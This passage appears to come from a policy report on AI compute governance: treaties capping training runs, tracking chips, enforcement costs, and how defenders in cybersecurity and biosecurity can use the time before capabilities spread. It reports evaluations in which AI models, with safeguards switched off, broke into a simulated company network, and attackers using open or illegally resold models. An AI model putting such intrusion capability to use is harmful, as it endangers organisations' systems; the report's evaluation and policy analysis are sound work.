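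It is too late to withhold models that developers have already published. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of them open. Their proposed treaty would let people keep using these models but ban further training of any one of them with more than 10²³ operations, to stop anyone from using a little compute to turn an old model into a much stronger one.

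### Gathering the chips in monitored data centres

*The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of MIRI, builds on the same treaty and analyses a fuller system of control. States would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. They would move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, and track new chips so that only those centres received them. They would also restrict research that could undermine the compute limit, such as work on more capable general models. Rival states would check each other's compliance. People could keep using existing AI systems, because Barnett does not consider them catastrophically dangerous.

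Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days to find its clusters of more than 16 H100s and move them into declared sites, and the state would then update its register every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before transferring chips. Companies could keep their large data centres, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

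Large sites are the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They chose a limit of 16 H100s partly because the lower a limit is, the harder it is to enforce, and partly because few individuals own that many chips.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. Ansari rated 20 proposed hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud companies already keep billing records of who rented which chips and for how long. In cooperative data centres, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use. Meters built into the chips would give stronger evidence, but nobody has a working prototype. In general, the mechanisms that a treaty most needs are the least developed.

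Ansari argues that these devices need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. The IAEA works this way in nuclear plants, where it has more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals. Until similar equipment exists for chips, Scher and colleagues would put inspectors in the data centres. Before any training run above 10²² operations, the developer would have to show officials its code and data and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Few companies would welcome that, since their code and data are their main trade secrets.

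### Lowering the limit as methods improve

*Keep the Future Human* would give an international agency the power to lower the limit as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let the head of its technical body change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

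The treaty leaves little room for repeated cuts to its compute limit. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations and does not restrict runs below 10²². If the ban threshold had to fall as fast as the compute requirement, it would reach 10²² after 4.2 years at g = 3, two years at g = 10 and about 13 months at g = 60. The ban would then cover every run that the treaty had originally allowed with approval, including scientific and commercial ones, unless officials granted exemptions. Scher and colleagues provide for exemptions in areas such as medicine and self-driving cars.

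Lowering the legal limit also doesn't constrain unmonitored clusters, so the private allowance of 16 chips would have to shrink too.

### Memory limits for small clusters

Under Scher and colleagues' limit, a cluster needs monitoring if it is faster than 16 H100s or has more memory than the 1,280 gigabytes those chips have combined. The memory rule is meant to make it harder for many small clusters to train a large model together. *The Closing Window* suggests trying such a rule before cutting the number of chips.

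A memory limit would affect smaller groups of gaming cards than the speed limit does. If each card has 32 gigabytes of memory and a tenth of an H100's speed, 40 cards would reach the memory limit, but it would take 160 to reach the speed limit. Few households own even 40 such cards, so the intrusion would be small.

A published trillion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter takes up about 500 gigabytes, the memory of about six H100s or 15 gaming cards. To stop people from running such a model privately, the limit would have to fall to that size, and many university groups own that much equipment.

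### Chips that report where they are

Governments could also require chips to prove their location. *The Closing Window* recommends that the next generation of AI chips work only while they are proving where they are, using a mechanism that is always on and resists tampering.

The US Congress is considering a weaker version, the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to be able to check whether advanced chips have gone to a forbidden destination. The draft allows inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and counts "periodic on-site audits"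 as a security mechanism. The bill might therefore become law without any chip reporting its location.

The industry has publicly questioned whether the signals are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, told lawmakers in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America reports that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Both sides have an interest in the answer, and only a trial of the signals would settle the question.

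The bill is one of three on chips that lawmakers want to attach to the annual US defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed them for the first time on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. Congress has not yet passed the package.

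Perfect location checks would make the limit on China last only two to four months longer, the same gain that the earlier calculation gave for ending smuggling. They would be more useful in preparing for a treaty, because inspectors need to know where chips are to monitor them. But the way Washington is introducing the checks may make a treaty harder to reach, because China might later have to accept them on its own chips from a government that first used them against it. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, describes China's hostile response in July to the plan to put the three measures in the defence bill.

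### Keeping chipmaking concentrated

Tracking new chips is easier than finding old ones, because so few factories make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Probably only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process used for most AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips use.

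Scher and colleagues would put tighter controls on chipmaking equipment than on AI chips. A chip is useful for only a few years, but a factory can keep making new ones, so a state that joined the treaty, built factories and then left would be a lasting problem. States inside the treaty could normally buy chips from each other, but any sale of chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China. The two countries could also cap the world's yearly output of AI chips so that no state could build up a stockpile before leaving.

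*The Closing Window* adds that governments should discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent from large data centres instead. That would keep the chips in a few places, but small companies and universities would then depend on a few data centre operators, who could see how much compute each customer used and when.

Concentration also means that a few states decide who gets chips. China is already trying to build its own chip industry, and a treaty that froze the present arrangement would require it to give up much of that effort. Its leaders would probably want guaranteed supplies or a say over American production in return, which may be why the treaty gives China a veto.

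### The growing cost of enforcement

As a capability becomes cheaper, more people want it and can afford it, so a government has more people to watch. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, presents an economic model of this process.

Each actor in the model compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. At first the cost exceeds the value for nearly everyone. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, and enforcement has to stop a growing number beyond those the government is willing to allow. Controls can therefore weaken even if the government never changes its policy.

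Suppose, for illustration, that ten forbidden groups would pay for a capability when it first appears, and that the number of such groups doubles each time the cost falls tenfold. If g = 10 and chips also improve by a factor of 1.49 a year, the cost falls about 15-fold a year. After three years there are about 115 such groups, compared with about 39 if g = 3. If watching each group costs $1 million a year, the yearly bill at g = 10 rises from $10 million to about $115 million over those three years.

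The total cost of monitoring grows more slowly if each additional group costs little to monitor. A system that costs $20 million a year to run, plus $100,000 per group, would start at $21 million and reach only about $31 million. Location signals might work like this, because software that checks a thousand chips can check ten thousand for little more money. But such a system costs twice as much as the alternative at the start, so a government has to pay for it before the need is obvious.

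Sytsma finds that control collapses only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. A falling cost alone is therefore not enough to end control. Export controls and rules for cloud companies discourage actors for whom the capability is barely worth the price, but do much less to stop an actor who would pay ten times as much. Sytsma expects such measures to delay the spread of the capability rather than contain it permanently, and recommends enforcement whose cost grows slowly with the number of actors. The time gained should go into safeguards against the harm itself.

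### Whether scarce compute would slow the research

Researchers need chips to test new methods, so a limit on compute might also reduce g. Sastry and colleagues point out that developers with more compute can run more experiments. If a limit slowed discovery enough, it would last longer.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, an earlier paper by Barnett, tested this idea on past research. Barnett listed 36 advances used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and worked out how much compute the original researchers reported using for each. Nine needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Limiting every project to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the advances, as would limiting each to the compute that trained GPT-2.

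Barnett therefore expects little from caps alone, but losing half the advances could double the control window. This would happen if those advances accounted for half of the total saving on a logarithmic scale, because g would then fall to its square root, as in the last row of the table above.

The effect would probably be smaller in practice. Researchers under a cap would use their chips more carefully or run them for longer. Scarcity might also push them towards methods that work well in small training runs, and these methods help an outsider most. However, the count omits failed experiments and later checks that a method still helps in a large model, so the research used more compute than the papers reported.

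The advances also saved very different amounts of compute. The Transformer accounts for most of the saving that Gundlach and colleagues measured, but its developers used only about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on eight chips that were together less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Sixteen H100s could do that work in under two hours. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would not even require anyone to report an experiment that size.

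Some inventions, such as the Transformer, take little compute to discover but a lot to produce most of their gains. A compute cap would probably not have prevented the Transformer's discovery, but it would have denied small developers most of the later gains. If future advances follow the same pattern, a limit on training runs will slow small developers' progress more than it slows research.

Smaller improvements also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, including the move to the Transformer, the total compute saving at small scale was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings. An outsider who collects every published improvement should therefore gain less than the separate savings suggest.

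Compute caps may affect the discovery of new methods more in future. In Barnett's data, the compute used to develop new methods grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding nine methods that needed almost none. If that growth continues, the typical advance in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the treaty would ban a training run. But the growth may only reflect researchers using whatever chips they have, since experiments were larger where hardware was more plentiful. Barnett's data, like the Gundlach experiments, leave out post-training.

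### Restricting the research itself

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because limits on chips might not slow discovery enough. They concede this is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that if states limit only compute, better algorithms will keep making models more capable. *The Closing Window* reaches the same conclusion for any restraint meant to last more than a few months.

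The treaty would prohibit work that advances general AI capabilities or weakens verification. Developers of medium-sized models could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would check their training code for anything new. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field. States could interview them regularly, protect whistleblowers and use ordinary intelligence work. Monitoring them would become much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

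Secrecy about AI research would harm publishing most. It would probably slow developers trying to catch up, since DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 advances that Barnett traced in DeepSeek-V3 and learned the others from published work. But it would also affect academic researchers who have no interest in building dangerous models. Officials would have to decide which discoveries count as general progress, even though the same improvement in training might help both a medical model and a hacking tool.

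Nuclear history gives only limited reason to think that keeping algorithms secret would make a compute limit last longer, since most of the states that built enrichment plants did so without outside help. A leaked algorithm would do more damage than a leaked centrifuge design, because whoever gets it could use it without building a plant.

### Acting before the signs are clear

*The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how reversible each one is. Four are reversible, such as a state's refusal to admit inspectors. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the loss of track of existing chips, though a government that waits too long can still search for them. The other five are almost impossible to reverse. They include the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model, and continued algorithmic progress, since a government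 cannot make researchers forget a method.

Barnett does not expect a clear warning. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or knows before a model is trained what it will be able to do. Barnett therefore advises governments to take steps now that would not stop AI development: track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, fund research on monitoring devices, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and open talks between Washington and Beijing.

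Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work on demand. They think governments should build it even if they disagree about whether to use it. They acknowledge that it would be difficult, would slow the benefits of AI, and lacks a complete plan for what comes after a halt. They also see a moderate risk that it would entrench harmful governments or values.

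Early action has smaller downsides than a halt, but companies would still have to report more, buyers would have less privacy, and the danger might never arrive. Barnett calls these downsides relatively small but doesn't estimate them. MIRI researchers think superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, so they accept burdens that a government with a lower estimate of the risk might refuse.

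It is harder to get rivals to agree in advance than to get money in advance. *The Closing Window* cites the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites despite deep mistrust, but says world leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections for AI today. A government acting alone could still track its own chips and fund research on monitoring, and both would shorten the preparation for a later treaty.

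Tracking chips early could save years. On the estimates Ansari cites, meters on chips would come too late for the 3.7-year window at g = 10, largely because they would take four years to spread. Scher and colleagues think technicians could fit devices to chips in one or two years if authorities already knew where the chips were. The whole job, including development, would then take two and a half to six years, and the faster end of that range would fit inside the window.

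## Whether a capability is still dangerous once it is cheap

Chip tracking, secrecy and treaties can only postpone the day when an outsider gets hold of a given capability. The harm it can do by then depends partly on what defenders have done in the meantime. A program that breaks into last year's software is of little use once everyone has updated, but a recipe for a nerve agent will work as well in ten years as it does today.

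### Two effects of cheaper compute

Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, which lets smaller spenders reach existing capabilities, and a performance effect, which lets the largest spenders reach new ones.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on training, a smaller firm spends $10 million and a group of volunteers spends $100,000. Suppose also that the cost of any fixed capability falls tenfold a year, which is between the 4.5-fold fall implied by g = 3 and the 15-fold fall implied by g = 10, with chip improvements included. For each budget, the table shows how much the capability it buys each year would have cost in year 0.

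| Year | Company ($1 billion) | Firm ($10 million) | Volunteers ($100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $10 million | $100,000 |
| 1 | $10 billion | $100 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $100 billion | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 3 | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 4 | $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion |

If a capability costs $1 billion in year 0, the company gets it immediately, the firm in year 2 and the volunteers in year 4. By year 4, the company has a model that would have cost $10 trillion in year 0, so it is still 10,000 times ahead of the volunteers.

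The example assumes that all three know the same methods, never change their budgets and use only models they have trained themselves. In practice, the leading companies spend more each year, which widens the gap. But open releases narrow it by much more than that, since the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only four to seven months in hacking skills. If costs fall tenfold a year, they fall about threefold in half a year, so a defender with the best model has roughly a threefold lead over someone who downloads a free one, instead of a 10,000-fold lead.

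A lead in AI capability can also stop mattering when a task leaves little room for improvement. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a much better model gains almost nothing at that task. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling, and expect smaller actors to catch up as leaders approach one. Near a ceiling, a rich defender's remaining advantage is that it can run many more copies of its model.

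### Fixing weaknesses before the model spreads

In the hopeful case, defenders get the best models first and use them to find weaknesses in software before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Once a programmer has fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, attackers can no longer use an old model to exploit it. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors a critical period for building defences.

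Anthropic has been trying this since April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which gives software companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to look for flaws. AI models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

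But fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them. By 2 November, Glasswing had turned up 37,966 possible flaws. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 listed as fixed in Anthropic's public register, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compares that count with Anthropic's own dashboard, which shows that developers have published fixes for 629 flaws. Neither number includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and has an interest in a harsh verdict, but even 629 is less than 2% of the possible flaws found.

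People have to check what the model reports, and there are not enough of them. In early October, Anthropic said it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by November. He found that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six as minor. This may be a hopeful sign that a carefully maintained program has few serious flaws left for a model to find, but Stenberg still had to spend time checking the reports.

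Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to developers by 2 November. If developers keep publishing fixes at the pace of Glasswing's first seven months, they will need about four more years to deal with the rest. The pace may rise, because Anthropic now offers a tool that lets developers request scans and sort the results themselves. Other projects are already faster. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

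A published fix protects only those who install it. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are already known to be exploiting. The security company Rapid7 found that attackers began exploiting serious flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). A fix can even help attackers by showing where the flaw was, as when researchers used an open-weight model to turn Firefox's fixes into working attacks.

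If open models match a new hacking skill after four months, and the median organisation takes 87 days to install a fix, developers have about five weeks to find the flaw, confirm it and write the fix. With a seven-month lag, they have about four months. Half of organisations take longer than 87 days to install a fix, so some would be exposed even then.

### Old weaknesses and cheaper attacks

Defenders have another handicap, which Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, described in September. An attacker's program gets an immediate, clear signal of whether it has broken in, and automated tools work well with such signals. Defence often has no clear sign of success, and it takes place on live systems, where a bad patch can shut down the business it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to approve each risky step, and Chismon concluded that defenders "simply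 cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can", as Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Pilz and colleagues had already noted that automated defences might need permission to act on sensitive networks without human oversight.

At that point software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. The rise came soon afterwards. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

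The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools did nothing a typical attacker couldn't do. The tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. Attackers could now find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC thought that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of these attacks, and that the tools were easy to detect because they generated so much conspicuous network activity, though future versions might be harder to detect.

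This evidence supports part of the hopeful case. Cheap models did not break the defences of organisations that had maintained their systems well. But many organisations had not, and against them an old capability was as useful as ever. A better model in someone else's hands does not protect a company that leaves its keys exposed. The old capability did more damage as it became cheaper, because an attacker could try far more targets for the same money.

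The reassurance about good practice also applies only to the models attackers have now. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Two of OpenAI's newest models broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

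The conditions favoured the models, because the institute had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Still, if open models keep trailing by four to seven months, as they have recently, anyone could have this ability by the middle of 2027. AISI has warned against using past lags as forecasts, so organisations may have more or less time than that. Those that have only just mastered the basics would need to use the time to go further.

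### When a better model elsewhere does not help

The hopeful case depends on there being something to fix, which Pilz and colleagues point out is not true of every danger. They cite a review by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe of how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. The review found that this varied widely between military technologies and that missiles probably favour the attacker. Biology may be similar, since even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

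An attacker needs a new pathogen to work only once, while defenders have to notice the outbreak, identify the cause, develop a treatment, test it on people, manufacture it and distribute it to millions of patients. A better model can speed up the design of the treatment, but testing and manufacturing still take time. Some specialised biology models also need so little compute to train that outsiders can build them almost as soon as leading developers can, which gives defenders little head start.

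The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an extreme version of this problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Until physicists worked it out in the 1930s and 1940s, nobody could have known that a bomb would need material that is hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if there had been an easy way to release atomic energy, such as by sending an electric current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass, a case he calls "easy nukes".

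If a nuclear bomb could be made from glass, metal and batteries, the Livermore physicists of 1967 would have had a bomb as soon as they had a design. To control the ingredients, governments would have had to control all three. Bostrom argues that some people would use such a weapon even if doing so greatly harmed them. If only one person in ten million would, there would be about 800 such people today, compared with nine states that have nuclear weapons.

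Better weapons would not have helped much either. A government with thousands of large warheads cannot use them to stop someone from setting off a small bomb in a city. It can threaten to retaliate, but that works best against another government, which has territory and can be identified. Bostrom concludes that a civilisation in this position could probably survive only with extremely thorough policing and much stronger global governance, both of which carry serious dangers.

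The real cost of fissile material never came near this level. Kemp estimates that a small centrifuge plant costs $20 million. Such plants have become 5% cheaper each year, and at that rate the cost would take about 200 years to fall to $1,000. At the threefold yearly fall used in the AI examples, it would take nine years. Fissile material would then have gone from a problem involving a few dozen governments to one involving almost anyone within a decade.

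For a capability like this, a longer window only delays the harm unless someone uses the time to remove one of the other things an attacker needs. Even where a defence is possible in principle, better models might not provide it. Pilz and colleagues note that if advanced models turn out to be hard to control, defenders may be unable to rely on them, and careful developers may lose some of their lead by spending time on safety.

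### What a cheap model does not supply

In "easy nukes", both the knowledge and the materials are cheap, but AI could make the knowledge cheap without making the materials cheap. A model that explains how to design a bomb leaves its user roughly where the Livermore team was in 1967, with a design but no plutonium. Sytsma recommends guarding the specific inputs needed to turn a capability into harm, because they may stay scarce and governable even when the models no longer are. For biological weapons, the inputs to consider guarding are materials, laboratory equipment, skills and a means of delivery.

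Synthetic DNA is the most promising material to control. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls it the best current chokepoint in biology, because almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic relies on it. Companies make DNA to order, so they can check each order and the customer's identity. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* names oversight of these companies and safeguards on AI models as the two critical points for control.

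DNA is also getting cheaper to make, though. According to IFP, microbiologists spent $300,000 in 2002 to build the poliovirus genome from scratch, and the materials would now cost less than $1,000. The cost therefore fell about 1.3-fold a year, much more slowly than for AI but faster than for centrifuge plants. At that rate, a tenfold price increase would delay a buyer with a fixed budget by about nine years, compared with roughly 50 years for a centrifuge plant and one or two for an AI model. The 2002 figure may cover more than materials, in which case the real fall was slower.

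Price matters less if DNA suppliers refuse suspicious orders, so screening could work for longer than falling costs alone would suggest. But CSIS warns that AI tools for biological design may help people evade existing safeguards, and a list of known dangerous sequences may miss a new one. Buyers could also avoid suppliers altogether as laboratory machines that make DNA become cheaper and more common.

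Laboratory equipment is harder to guard because most of it has ordinary uses in medicine and research, though the law already restricts some of it. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) lists enforcing existing protections for materials and equipment among its priorities, along with watching for outbreaks, tracing their origin and checking records before DNA synthesis.

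The need for skills has been an important barrier, and AI may weaken it more than any other. James Frank's remark after the Livermore experiment, that understanding travels less easily than blueprints, is a reason to expect the barrier to last. But Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models could already guide motivated users through developing biological weapons. Guidance does not guarantee success in the laboratory, where experiments fail for reasons that the person doing them may not be able to describe to a model. Even so, a government would be unwise to count on a shortage of skills, because it cannot restore that shortage once models can teach them.

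Some weapons are harder to deliver than others. A nuclear bomb has to reach its target by missile, aircraft or truck, and many toxic agents are hard to spread effectively. But a contagious disease needs little delivery, because infected people carry it to others. This is one reason pandemics worry biosecurity researchers more than other biological attacks do.

Cyberattacks depend on far fewer inputs that can be guarded. Attackers need a computer, a connection and a target with a weakness, and the NCSC's account suggests that the software they need is easy to get. Sytsma's advice is therefore most useful for physical weapons, especially nuclear ones, because an AI model cannot reduce the separative work (SWU) needed to make a bomb's worth of uranium and inspectors already monitor the enrichment plants.

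These controls depend less on the window than fixing software does. Fixing software requires finding and repairing thousands of separate weaknesses before a model spreads, whereas a working system of DNA screening would remain useful afterward. Governments still need the window to write the rules and persuade suppliers in other countries to follow them, because one supplier that does not check its orders can serve customers the others refuse.

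### Adapting to a capability that has spread

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, treat guarding inputs as part of a larger task. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. They compare restricting models to cutting carbon emissions, and adaptation to adjusting society to the climate change that still occurs. They start from the premise that restricting models becomes less workable as more people can train them, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Removing knowledge of viruses from a model might hinder a terrorist, but it would also hinder medical students.

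Bernardi and colleagues trace a harm from the development of a capability through its spread, its use and the first damage to the wider consequences. Adaptation can act at the last three stages. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving up access to secret files. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff contact details private, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It can defend itself by training staff to spot such emails and letting very few people open the most sensitive files. It can also reduce the consequences of a theft, which they call remedy, by keeping false documents among the real ones so that a buyer cannot trust what the thief sells.

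Adaptation depends less on a technical lead than Glasswing does, because the company can take these measures without having a better model than the criminal. But many of them take years. An electricity company that wants spare equipment in case an attack damages its network has to order, pay for and install it. If a capability takes six months to spread, the company has to start before it knows exactly what the capability will be.

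Later work has applied similar thinking to biology. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) presents the proceedings of a workshop on the subject. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes an August RAND report that set out nine strategies for reducing the risk. According to the RAND report, the risk is potentially catastrophic but manageable if governments, scientists, health services and technology companies develop suitable safeguards. That condition is demanding because these groups have different interests and would have to act before an attack made the need obvious.

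Bernardi and colleagues distinguish adapting in advance from adapting after harm appears, which societies have often done. Britain reduced pedestrian deaths with speed limits and road safety campaigns after cars had killed many people. Companies can learn from break-ins in the same way, and most survive them. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone learned from it, so the defences have to be ready when the capability becomes cheap. A longer window helps most with that kind of danger, but only if governments use it to secure the DNA supply and prepare for outbreaks.
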